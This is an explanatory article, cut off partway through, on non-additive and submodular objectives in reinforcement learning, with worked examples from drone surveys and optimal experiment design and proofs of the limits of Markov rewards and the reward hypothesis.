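# Non-additive objectives in reinforcement learning: misspecified rewards in experiment design and AI alignment

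## Rewards, trajectories and visited states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. In the standard version, the designer fixes a reward for each situation in advance and scores a whole attempt by adding up its rewards, which works for many goals but not all.

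Suppose a drone surveying gorilla nests receives a reward at every moment for the nests in view. It will find the spot with the most nests and hover there until its time runs out, because that spot gives more reward per minute than any other. The conservationists wanted a survey of the whole reserve, but they get footage of one clearing. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) reports this behaviour in a simulated drone over a map of real nest counts. The fault was in the objective, not the training. A second look at the same nests adds almost nothing to a survey, but a sum of rewards counts it as much as the first.

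### The Markov decision process

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state for every state and action. It also has a starting state, a reward for each state, and a horizon (the number of steps before the attempt ends). "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

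The rest of this section uses a toy version of the survey. Three areas lie in a row: a forest with 6 nests, a meadow with 3 and a marsh with 1. The drone starts over the meadow, and at each step it can stay or fly to a neighbouring area. An attempt covers four steps, counting the start, and the reward at each step is the number of nests in view.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A memoryless, or Markovian, policy depends only on the current state and sometimes the time step. A history-dependent policy depends on everything that has happened so far in the attempt. A trajectory, or run, is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards along the run. Many textbooks discount later rewards, shrinking each one by a constant factor for every step of delay. The discounted sum is still additive, because the discount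 depends on the time step and not on which other states the agent visited.

### The expected sum as an inner product

Suppose the drone follows a memoryless policy. Over the meadow, it tosses a fair coin and flies to the forest on heads or the marsh on tails. Over the forest or the marsh, it stays put, so only two runs are possible.

| Run | Probability | Return | Share of time in forest | Share in meadow | Share in marsh |
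|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meadow, forest, forest, forest | 1/2 | 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 21 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| meadow, marsh, marsh, marsh | 1/2 | 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Average over runs | | 13.5 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The shares in the bottom row are the policy's visitation distribution, which the literature writes as d. Now put the rewards in a list in the same order, r = (6, 3, 1), multiply each by the matching share, and add:

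r·d = 6 × 3/8 + 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/8 = 3.375

This is the inner product of r and d, which is the average reward per step. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) write the standard objective in this form in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. Multiplying 3.375 by the four steps gives 13.5, the average return in the table. The factor of four is the same for every policy, so it does not change which policy is best. Some papers, such as *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024), avoid this factor by counting expected visits instead of shares of time.

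The two calculations agree because, when r is fixed, averaging the scores of individual runs gives the same result as scoring the average of the runs. An additive objective therefore depends on the agent's behaviour only through d, so two policies with the same visitation distribution get the same score, however different their individual runs are.

### Why sums are convenient

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, the mathematician Richard Bellman (1954) proposed that a planner needs only a rule for what to do from the current state. He thought that finding the best plan by listing and comparing every possible run required far too much information. He based his proposal on what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must form an optimal plan for the state it led to.

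The principle lets a planner work backwards from the last step, where an area's value is its own reward. At each earlier step, an area's value is its own reward plus the best value reachable at the next step.

| Area | Value at step 4 | Value at step 3 | Value at step 2 | Value at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 12 = 18 | 6 + 18 = 24 |
| Meadow | 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 12 = 15 | 3 + 18 = 21 |
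| Marsh | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 15 = 16 |

From the meadow at step 1, the best total is 21, which the drone gets by flying to the forest and staying there. With four steps, using the table saves very little work over brute force, but with a hundred steps, the table has 300 entries while there are more than 10^29 possible routes.

All of this holds because adding the same constant to every option doesn't change which option is best. By the time the drone reaches step 3, the rewards it has already collected are such a constant, so it can choose the best continuation without a record of its past. The visitation distribution d leads to the same conclusion. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) restates a classical lemma that for any history-dependent policy there is a memoryless one with the same d. In each state, the memoryless policy takes each action as often as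 the original policy takes it there on average. With a fixed horizon, it matches these frequencies separately at each step. Since an additive score depends only on d, the two policies score exactly the same.

One of Bellman's examples shows why the choice of state matters. A miner has one fragile machine and two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza. Each successful dig removes a fixed fraction of the gold left in a mine, and each attempt risks wrecking the machine for good. Returns diminish, as they do for the drone, because each successful dig leaves less gold for the next. The total is still an ordinary sum, and Bellman's method handles it, because the state records how much gold is left in each mine and so reflects past digging. The toy drone's state is only its location, which doesn't show which nests it has already counted. Adding that record to the state would solve the problem, but it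 would greatly increase the number of states.

### When the other visited states matter

To score a survey properly, the designer needs a function of the whole run. A set function, which assigns a number to a set, can take the set of visits in a run as its input, where a visit is a pair of a time step and an area. Let F be the number of different nests the drone sees during the run. A run that covers the meadow and the forest scores 9, and one that covers all three areas scores 10.

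The marginal gain of a visit x, given a set B of other visits, is the amount that x adds to the score:

Δ(x | B) = F(B ∪ {x}) − F(B)

A visit to the forest has a marginal gain of 6 if it is the first, and 0 if B already contains one. An objective is additive if the marginal gain of every visit is the same whatever B contains, and non-additive if any visit's gain depends on B. *Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) calls a fixed score per state a local reward and a score for the whole run a global reward.

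F adds up the nests in the distinct areas the drone visits, so visiting three areas with 6, 3 and 1 nests gives 10. Returning to one of those areas adds nothing, so F is not a sum over visits. As Prajapat and colleagues point out, counting each place only once is enough to create diminishing returns, even when the places are unrelated.

Any run's score can still be written as a sum over its steps, where each step contributes its marginal gain given the steps before it. The hovering run (meadow, forest, forest, forest) collects 3, 6, 0 and 0, for a total of 9. A tour (meadow, forest, meadow, marsh) collects 3, 6, 0 and 1, for a total of 10. Under the summed reward, the hovering run scored higher, 21 to 13. The ranking flips only because the reward for a visit now depends on the steps before it.

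Non-additive rewards can follow patterns other than diminishing returns. De Santi and colleagues also describe an agent that designs molecules by choosing atoms one at a time, where a certain combination can be worth more than its parts. Other rewards fall between additive ones and those that count only first visits. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) models drones that monitor road traffic. A road's value drops to zero when a drone observes it, then recovers as the information goes stale, reaching a fraction 1 − e^(−βℓ) of its full value after ℓ steps. If the recovery rate β is very high, a single drone's repeat visits earn almost full value and its score is close to additive. If β is zero, only the first observation of each road counts.

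When the score is non-additive, a policy that ignores the past can score lower than one that remembers it. Suppose that wind decides the toy drone's first move and carries it to the forest half the time and to the marsh the other half. At step 3 the drone can be back over the meadow with one move left, and it should go to whichever of the two it has not yet seen. A history-dependent policy can do this and scores 10 on every run. A memoryless policy, even one with a clock, must treat both cases the same way, and the best it can do is head for the forest every time, which averages 9.5. The example depends on randomness, because without the wind the drone could fix the whole route in advance and follow it by the clock. Prajapat and colleagues prove that memory brings no advantage when the starting state and the transitions are deterministic.

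*AETDICE* (2026) gives a numerical example in which an agent collects two kinds of reward and the score rises with the product of the two totals. In one state, the agent has three actions, which lead to final totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The products are 9, 16 and 9, so the second action is best. If the agent arrives in that state with 2 extra units of the first reward, the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9). The products are then 11, 24 and 27, so the third action is best, even though the state and the available actions are the same.

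### Form, content and optimisation

The hovering drone is one of several kinds of failure, which need different fixes. The proxy objective is what the training algorithm maximises, and it can differ from the goal people had in mind. The proxy is misspecified when that difference changes which behaviour scores best. A useful test is to ask what a perfect optimiser of the proxy would do.

A proxy can have the wrong form, so that no choice of its parameters makes the intended behaviour score higher than the alternatives. This happens in the toy survey if the designer can only assign a fixed reward to each state. Let the rewards for forest, meadow and marsh be f, g and h. The tour's total reward is f + 2g + h, while shuttling between meadow and forest gives 2f + 2g, and shuttling between meadow and marsh gives 2g + 2h. The tour beats the forest shuttle only if h > f and the marsh shuttle only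 if f > h, which cannot both hold. Rewards that depend on the time step would avoid this problem (for example, rewarding the forest at step 2 and the marsh at step 4), but the designer would then have planned the route by hand, and one gust of wind would spoil it. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that fixed rewards are inadequate for a much wider class of goals, which depend on the visitation distribution through a curved function instead of a weighted sum.

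A proxy can have a suitable form, scoring the whole run, and still reward the wrong thing. If the drone's coverage score relies on an incorrect map of likely nest sites, even a perfect optimiser will cover the wrong valleys. Or suppose the rangers want to know whether the number of nests is growing. They need a second count in the same place some time later, but a score that rewards each area only once gives the drone no reason to go back. Replacing the sum with a set function removes the incentive to hover, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good survey.

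An agent can also do badly on the right objective because it is poorly optimised. Prajapat and colleagues placed an agent in a corridor between two rooms, scored it on the total area it saw, and gave it just enough time to cover both rooms. A memoryless policy with a clock can do this perfectly, but training did not find one. The memoryless agent settled on exploring mainly one side, while a version with access to its history learned to explore the other room as well. Rewriting the score would have been the wrong fix for this failure. More training would not help the hovering drone, however, because it already scores close to the maximum.

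Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Prajapat and colleagues prove that when runs are scored with diminishing returns, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best possible score on every problem. This holds even when transitions are deterministic and the agent therefore needs no memory. The result concerns the worst case, however, and their own training method still did better than training on the summed reward in the survey task and most of the others they tried.

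## Experiment design and diversity as goals whose value depends on combinations of states

The drone in the toy survey counted nests without error, so a second visit to an area added nothing. Most scientific measurements contain random error, which makes a repeat reading worth something, though less than the first. The experimenter has to decide how to divide a limited number of readings, a problem statisticians call optimal experiment design. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, trace it to agricultural trials in the early twentieth century. Its uses now include placing sensors, designing clinical trials and planning flights for aircraft that carry instruments.

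### Why information adds up and uncertainty does not

Suppose a scientist wants to know the pollution level at two sites. Before the first reading, the scientist's guess has a variance (average squared error) of 4 at site 1 and 1 at site 2. The two levels are independent, so a reading at one site gives no information about the other. Each reading equals the true level plus an independent random error with variance 1. The levels and errors are Gaussian. The budget covers four readings.

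The uncertainty is easiest to follow through its inverse, the precision. At site 1 the precision starts at 1/4, and each reading adds 1, which is one divided by the noise variance. After n readings the variance is therefore

1 / (1/4 + n)

This gives variances of 4, 0.8, 0.444, 0.308 and 0.235 after zero to four readings. Each reading raises the precision by the same amount, but the first cuts the variance by 3.2 and the fourth by only 0.07.

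With several unknowns, the precision becomes a matrix. Let φ(x) be a list of numbers that describes how strongly a reading at x responds to each unknown. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², the readings x₁ to xₙ have the information matrix

M = (1/σ²) × [φ(x₁)φ(x₁)ᵀ + … + φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ]

In the example, φ is (1, 0) at site 1 and (0, 1) at site 2, so M has the two sites' counts on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The covariance matrix is Σ = (M + P)⁻¹, where P is the prior precision matrix, and its diagonal holds the remaining variances. Each reading adds the same term to M regardless of the other readings, but the inversion makes Σ non-additive over readings.

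The agent can instead be rewarded for information directly, for instance through the trace of M (the sum of its diagonal entries), which avoids the inversion. That score is additive, but Huan and colleagues warn that maximising it is not equivalent to minimising the variances. In the example, every reading adds 1 to the trace wherever the scientist takes it, so all the ways of dividing four readings get the same score and the trace is no use for choosing between them.

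### The A, D and E criteria and mutual information

To rank designs, the experimenter has to reduce Σ to a single number. The classical ways of doing so have letters for names.

| Criterion | Quantity it minimises | Meaning | In the two-site example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | trace of Σ | average variance of the unknowns | sum of the two variances |
| D | determinant of Σ | volume of the region that probably contains the true values | product of the two variances |
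| E | largest eigenvalue of Σ | variance of the worst-determined combination of unknowns | larger of the two variances |

A different approach, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, starts from information theory. Let f be the unknown quantity and y the readings. Their mutual information is

I(y; f) = H(y) − H(y|f)

H(y) is the entropy of the readings, which measures how unpredictable they are in advance. H(y|f) is the unpredictability that noise would still cause if the scientist already knew f. The experimenter maximises the difference between the two, called the mutual information, which measures how much the readings reveal about f. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(f) − H(f|y), the expected reduction in uncertainty about f, and is also called expected information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes it as widely adopted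 in modern work.

A Gaussian quantity with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πe·v), measured in nats. The scientist's prediction of a first reading at site 1 has variance 4 + 1 = 5. Knowing the true level would reduce this variance to 1. The gain is the difference in entropy, ½ ln 5 − ½ ln 1 = 0.805 nats. At site 2, the same calculation gives ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats.

Two readings at site 1 yield less than twice the 0.805 nats from one, because both measure the same true level and the first helps to predict the second. Each has variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so the determinant of their covariance matrix is 25 − 16 = 9, and the gain is ½ ln 9 = 1.099 nats. The difference of 0.511 nats is the information the two readings share.

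Huan and colleagues show that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, maximising mutual information gives the same design as the D criterion with a prior. Mutual information also applies to models that are neither linear nor Gaussian.

### Four readings at two sites

With n₁ readings at site 1 and n₂ at site 2, the total information gain is ½ ln(1 + 4n₁) + ½ ln(1 + n₂). Suppose a designer gives an agent a fixed reward of 0.805 for each reading at site 1 and 0.347 for each reading at site 2, which are the gains from the first reading at each site.

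| Readings at site 1 / site 2 | Sum of fixed rewards | True information gain | Sum of variances (A) | Larger variance (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 3.219 | ½ ln 17 = 1.417 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| 3 / 1 | 2.761 | ½ ln 26 = 1.629 | 0.808 | 0.500 |
| 2 / 2 | 2.303 | ½ ln 27 = 1.648 | 0.778 | 0.444 |
| 1 / 3 | 1.844 | ½ ln 20 = 1.498 | 1.050 | 0.800 |
| 0 / 4 | 1.386 | ½ ln 5 = 0.805 | 4.200 | 4.000 |

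The agent takes all four readings at site 1. The designer's sum is 3.219 nats, but the agent has gained only 1.417 and has learned nothing about site 2. The even split is best on all three criteria. Most of the improvement comes from moving one reading to site 2, which adds 0.212 nats. Moving a second adds only 0.019.

The marginal gain of a reading explains the pattern. *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields* (2025) gives this gain as ½ ln(1 + u/σ²), where u is the variance remaining at the site. After one reading at site 1, u there has dropped from 4 to 0.8, and a second reading would gain 0.294. A first reading at site 2 would gain 0.347, so it is the better choice. A scientist who picks the largest gain each time reads site 1, site 2, site 1, then site 2, which is the best split.

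Maio and Alexanderian (2025), in *On submodularity of the expected information gain*, give a short proof that these gains never rise when the errors are independent. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the scientist is considering a reading whose true value has variance a. Another reading, whose true value has variance b and covariance c with the first, lowers a by c²/(1 + b), which is never negative. For a repeat at site 1, a, b and c are all 4, so a falls to 4 − 16/5 = 0.8, as before. For readings at different sites, c is zero, so neither reading changes the other's variance.

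The same formula also applies to places that are similar but not identical. Mutný, Janik and Krause (2022), in *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains*, simulate a drone that estimates the abundance of a genus of African trees. Their model predicts abundance from slope and altitude, so flying over one hillside reduces the value of visiting a similar one, even if it is far away.

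The three criteria agree on the two sites, but a change of units can make them disagree. If the scientist reports site 2 in units ten times smaller, all its variances grow a hundredfold. The determinant grows by the same factor for every split, so the D criterion ranks the splits as before. Under the A criterion, the best choice is now to take all four readings at site 2, which gives a sum of variances of 24, against 33.8 for the even split. The E criterion gives the same choice. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026), which applies these criteria to the settings of scientific instruments, uses dimensionless parameters to fix the relative scale.

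The experimenter must also decide what the information should be about. Huan and colleagues describe a simulated source that releases a substance into a moving fluid. The best position for a single sensor is very different depending on whether the goal is to locate the source or to predict the later concentration at a given point. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, criticise the common shortcut of putting each new sensor wherever its reading is hardest to predict. This often places sensors along the edge of the area, where part of their range falls outside it. Sometimes the form of the model is also unknown. The discovery system in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) scores an experiment by adding the information it gives about which family of models is right to the information it gives about the parameters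 within that family.

### When the experimenter has to travel

So far, the scientist could take each reading anywhere. When that is possible and readings have diminishing returns, repeatedly choosing the reading with the largest marginal gain is a good method. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (Alexanderian, 2025) reproduces the classical proof that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score, provided that extra readings never lower the score.

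Now suppose the scientist starts at site 1 and has time for four readings, and crossing to site 2 takes as long as one reading. Staying at site 1 still yields 1.417 nats. Taking two readings there, crossing, and taking one at site 2 yields ½ ln 18 = 1.445 nats, so crossing is slightly better. A scientist following the step-by-step rule never crosses, because another reading at site 1 always yields some information and crossing yields none. If crossing takes as long as two readings, the best plan that includes it yields only ½ ln 10 = 1.151 nats. The scientist should then stay at site 1, and maximizing the fixed rewards leads to the same choice, though for the wrong reason.

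In that version the scientist chooses a path. If movement is unreliable, the scientist can choose only a policy, which makes some paths more likely than others. Suppose the wind sometimes turns the boat back and the attempt still uses one step. After two readings at site 1, a successful crossing leads to a total of 1.445 nats. A failed one leaves time for a third reading at site 1, for a total of ½ ln 13 = 1.282 nats. The attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 82% of the time.

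Real experiments have many such restrictions. *Transition Constrained Bayesian Optimization via Markov Decision Processes* (Folch, Shafei and colleagues, 2024) considers a vehicle that looks for pollution in a river while following the current, so it cannot return to a place it has passed. The paper also studies chemical reactors whose inputs can change only slowly. The value of the data depends on which states the system visits, not on their order, but the order determines which sets of states are reachable. In a drug study by Mutný and colleagues, the states are moments in a patient's treatment, and a policy is a schedule of at most five blood samples with a minimum gap between them.

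The information matrix for a run is the sum of the matrices for its visits, so designers can avoid comparing every possible run. Mutný and colleagues use this to optimise over visit frequencies instead of whole runs, and their MARKOV-DESIGN algorithm chooses each new policy using the data collected so far.

In the two-site example, the remaining variance depends on where the scientist measured and not on the readings, so a full plan made in advance is as good as one revised after each result. But in many non-linear models, a surprising result changes which measurement is best. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Single-Pixel Imaging using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats design as a search for a policy that responds to the results.

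### Coverage, quotas and variety

Several goals that involve no statistics have the same structure. In a coverage problem, each state reveals a region, and the score is the area of the union of the revealed regions. If two stops each reveal 10 hectares and their views overlap by 4, they cover 16 together, so the second stop adds only 6. Prajapat and colleagues score their gorilla survey this way, with a disk around each drone position and more weight where nests are dense.

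With quotas, repeats keep their full value for a while and then lose all of it. In Prajapat and colleagues' item-collection task, an agent on a grid gathers items from several groups, and the score is

F = Σᵢ min(number collected from group i, quota of group i)

Suppose there are two groups, and at most two items from each count toward the score. Four items from the first group score 2, while two from each group score 4. A fixed reward of 1 per item gives both selections a total of 4, so the agent will take whichever four items are closest.

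A designer who wants only variety can use the entropy of the visited states. If a run has T steps and visits state s on c(s) of them, its entropy is the sum over states of −(c(s)/T) ln(c(s)/T). With four steps and two states, a 4/0 split scores 0, a 3/1 split 0.562 and an even split 0.693. Repeat visits can lower a state's contribution. With T fixed at 4, it falls from 0.347 after two visits to 0.216 after three and 0 after four.

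De Santi and colleagues list state entropy among the objectives with diminishing returns. State entropy has this property if T is the planned length of the run, but not if T is the number of steps so far, because the first step always scores zero and a second step to a new state gains ln 2. Entropy also does not account for similarity between states. Two neighbouring spots with the same view count as fully different states, whereas a coverage score would add nothing for the second.

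### Complementary states

Some states are worth more together than apart, like the atoms in the molecule example of De Santi and colleagues. Their score for this counts how many members of each favoured set Sᵢ the run τ contains, and raises the count to a power β greater than 1:

F(τ) = Σᵢ |τ ∩ Sᵢ|^β

With β = 2, the first atom from a set gains 1, the second 3 and the third 5. Suppose the agent picks four atoms from two large sets. Taking all four from one set scores 16, a 3/1 split scores 10 and an even split scores 8, so the agent now does best by concentrating on one set. A fixed reward of 1 per atom, equal to the first gain, gives every split the same score. It understates the value of later atoms from the same set, whereas at the two sites the first gain overstated the value of later readings.

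The example is only an illustration, because real molecules also depend on how their atoms connect. Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for instance, contain the same atoms. A usable version would need states that also record where each atom goes. De Santi and colleagues ran their experiment on a 400-cell grid, using a score that added a synergy term like this one to a coverage term. Their agent scored well above the best policy for a sum of single-state rewards.

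Information can be complementary too. In Alexanderian's example, three sensors measure different mixtures of three unknowns, and the errors of sensors 2 and 3 have a correlation of one half. If only sensor 1 is running, adding sensor 2 gains 0.661 nats. If sensor 3 is also running, the gain rises to 0.784 nats, because sensor 3 helps the scientist estimate sensor 2's error and subtract it. If the errors were independent, running sensor 3 would instead reduce the gain to 0.602 nats.

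In a more extreme example from Krause and Guestrin, an experimenter wants to know only whether the results of two fair coin tosses differ. Looking at one coin gives no information about this, but looking at both gives the answer. The gain from looking at either coin first is zero, so an agent given these gains as fixed rewards has no reason to look at either, and neither does one that follows the largest marginal gain. Krause and Guestrin prove that information gain has diminishing returns if the readings are independent of each other once the quantity of interest is known. The two-site example meets this condition, because only separate errors remain. The coins violate it, because someone who knows whether they differ can infer one result from the other. If the experimenter instead wanted to know both results, each coin would be worth exactly one bit, and a fixed reward would be enough.

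## What no fixed per-state reward can express

No fixed rewards could make the toy drone prefer its tour to shuttling between two areas. Many other goals have the same problem, and two short proofs show why.

### Two short proofs

The contradiction behind the tour arises with just two places. Suppose an agent makes two visits, each to A or B, and the designer prefers any run that includes both places to one that repeats a place. If each visit to A adds a fixed reward a and each visit to B adds b, a run that includes both totals a + b. This exceeds the 2a from AA only if b > a, and the 2b from BB only if a > b, so no values of a and b produce the designer's preference.

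Rewards that depend on the time step can favour one order, such as A then B, but not both orders. Let a₂ and b₂ be the rewards for A and B at the second step. AB beats AA only if b₂ > a₂, while BA beats BB only if a₂ > b₂. Discounting only shrinks the second-step rewards, so it fails for the same reason.

Another kind of goal concerns averages. Suppose the designer wants the agent to spend half its time in each of two states. If p is the share of time in A, the average reward is

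r·d = pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

This is linear in p, so the best choice is p = 1 if a is larger than b and p = 0 if b is larger. If the two are equal, every p scores the same, so an even split is optimal, but so is never leaving A. No values of a and b make an even split the only best choice.

The argument extends to any number of states. The visitation distributions an agent can achieve form a shape with flat sides and corners, and a linear function over such a shape always has a maximum at a corner. If a point elsewhere does equally well, so does the whole edge or face around it. The corners belong to deterministic policies, so an additive reward never requires the agent to randomise. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that an animal with a limited risk budget might need to randomise, for instance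 by foraging half the time. The even split is a simple case of Zahavy and colleagues' result on goals that are curved functions of the visitation distribution.

### The reward hypothesis

These goals look like counterexamples to the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's 2004 proposal that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field.

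Whether the proofs refute it depends on what counts as expressing a goal with a reward. One standard is that the desired policy should be optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can meet this standard, because the designer can give a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for all others. The toy drone's tour isn't such a policy, because the drone leaves the meadow for the forest the first time and for the marsh the second.

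Skalse and Abate think this standard is too weak. Training on a complex problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. They therefore ask whether a reward can reproduce the designer's whole ranking of policies.

### Sets of acceptable policies

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants, and an agent, Bob, who learns only from rewards. Alice can state her task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of runs of a fixed length. A reward expresses a task about policies if the policies' expected discounted returns from the starting state respect Alice's preferences. For a task about runs, the returns of the runs must respect her preferences.

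The paper assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies, a given discount factor, and a reward that depends only on the latest step. It does not consider whether the reward makes learning easy. For each of the three kinds of task, it proves that in some environments, some tasks of that kind have no suitable reward.

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts only policies that take a different action in each state. To make this concrete, suppose Bob alternates between two sites with a camera and a thermometer. He always uses the same instrument at a given site, and Alice wants each instrument used at one site, whichever way round. Write V(c,t) for the value of using the camera at site 1 and the thermometer at site 2. Bob's choice of instrument doesn't affect where he goes next, so each value is a site 1 part plus a site 2 part. Therefore

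V(c,t) + V(t,c) = V(c,c) + V(t,t)

because both sides contain the same four parts. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger. This is the argument about A and B again, with policies in place of runs. "Always move in the same direction" is another task that no reward can express, if the agent is on a grid and the state records only its position.

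Whether a reward can express a preference also depends on how "acceptable" is defined. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except using the thermometer at both sites. If the three acceptable policies must tie for best, then by the same equation the fourth must tie with them too, so no reward works. If they only have to beat the fourth, Alice can set a lower reward for the thermometer at each site. Abel and colleagues require the tie in their main definition, but the weaker requirement is enough for a designer who only wants to rule out bad policies.

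Another counterexample uses two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish them, but the designer doesn't seem to lose anything as a result.

Given a task and an environment, Abel and colleagues can test whether a suitable reward exists. The test works because a policy's value is an inner product of rewards and expected visits, so it is linear in the rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, it has three steps:

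1. Compute the expected discounted visits for each acceptable policy, and for each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value and each of these neighbours to be worse by at least a margin ε.
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

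If the largest ε is positive, the corresponding rewards express the task; otherwise, no rewards do. In the camera and thermometer example, the neighbours are the two policies that each use a single instrument throughout, and the equation above rules out any positive ε.

The test runs in polynomial time if the rewards can be any real numbers. Restricting them to a finite list of values makes the problem NP-hard. Alice also has to know Bob's environment, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

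To see how common the problem is, the paper tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. People don't choose goals at random, so the exact share means little for practice. The share of expressible tasks also fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Such trends may depend on the environments chosen, as the paper notes, but this one makes sense for a goal like "survey the reserve by any good route", which accepts very different policies.

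### The axioms behind an additive reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask what conditions a person's preferences must meet for an additive reward to exist. They start with preferences over runs and over lotteries, which assign a probability to each run. They add one new condition to four from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who used those four in the 1940s to define rational choice under uncertainty.

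| Axiom | Requirement | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two lotteries are comparable, even if the result is a tie | Finding justice and mercy impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into A and B, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged | Some limits on average risk |
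| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety above everything else |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two continuations multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ from 0 to 1 | Wanting variety within a run |

The first four axioms guarantee a utility u for every run, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A designer could then reward each step by the change in u, which is the marginal gain from the first section. That reward depends on the whole run so far. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. For a first step t and continuations A and B, it requires

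u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, each depending only on the current step, such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every continuation h. Because γ can vary from step to step, the theorem covers plain sums, discounted sums and tasks that end partway through.

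The preference for visiting both A and B satisfies the first four axioms, so it is rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard. One suitable utility gives AB and BA a score of 1 and AA and BB a score of 0. B is then the better continuation after A, and A is better after B. This violates only the fifth axiom, under which the first step may shrink the difference between two continuations but may not reverse their ranking. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) builds its theory on a "memoryless" condition of this kind, which leads to a reward plus a multiplier on everything that follows. A plain sum of rewards needs a stronger condition.

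The goal of spending half the time in each of two states, A and B, can break different axioms depending on what the designer means. If every run should be evenly split, only the fifth axiom fails. If only the average over runs matters, independence fails. Suppose the designer considers a run spent entirely in A exactly as good as one spent entirely in B. Independence then implies that a coin toss between the two runs is no better than either. But the designer prefers the toss, because it meets the target on average and neither run does.

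Limits on average harm can also violate independence. Suppose a wildlife survey may disturb at most 0.5 animals on average. A cautious plan yields 5 nests and no disturbances. A bold plan yields 10 nests but one disturbance, which exceeds the limit, so the cautious plan is better. If each plan is instead carried out with probability one half, and otherwise no survey takes place, the cautious plan averages 2.5 nests, while the bold plan averages 5 nests and 0.5 disturbances. The bold plan is now within the limit, so the ranking reverses. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, argued that constrained problems challenge the hypothesis, and Bowling and colleagues constructed a reversal of this kind in response.

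Continuity fails when one outcome is so bad that no benefit can make up for even a tiny chance of it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that such a "safety first" preference needs a reward with two numbers. The agent compares policies on safety and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties.

Are these preferences unreasonable, or are the axioms too strict? Bowling and colleagues present the axioms as the exact conditions for the hypothesis to hold, but don't insist that every goal must meet them. Hamidi and Deacon argue that living things violate two of them, completeness and independence. They say completeness fails because organisms in different ecological niches have no common ranking. This is not very convincing, because a single organism might still be able to rank its own options. They also argue that an animal's needs are minimum requirements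 to satisfy, not quantities to maximise, and that this can break independence. The survey example supports their mathematical point, but it also shows that limits on averages can have odd results, since staying at home half the time makes the bold plan acceptable.

### Several objectives, risk and possibilities

Skalse and Abate apply the stricter standard, a correct ranking of all policies, to three families of practical goals. In the first, the designer has several rewards and a rule for combining their expected totals. They prove that if any single reward reproduces the ranking given by this rule, then some fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Apart from degenerate cases, no single reward can therefore express the goals of maximising the smallest total, putting the rewards in strict order of priority, or maximising one total once another has reached a threshold.

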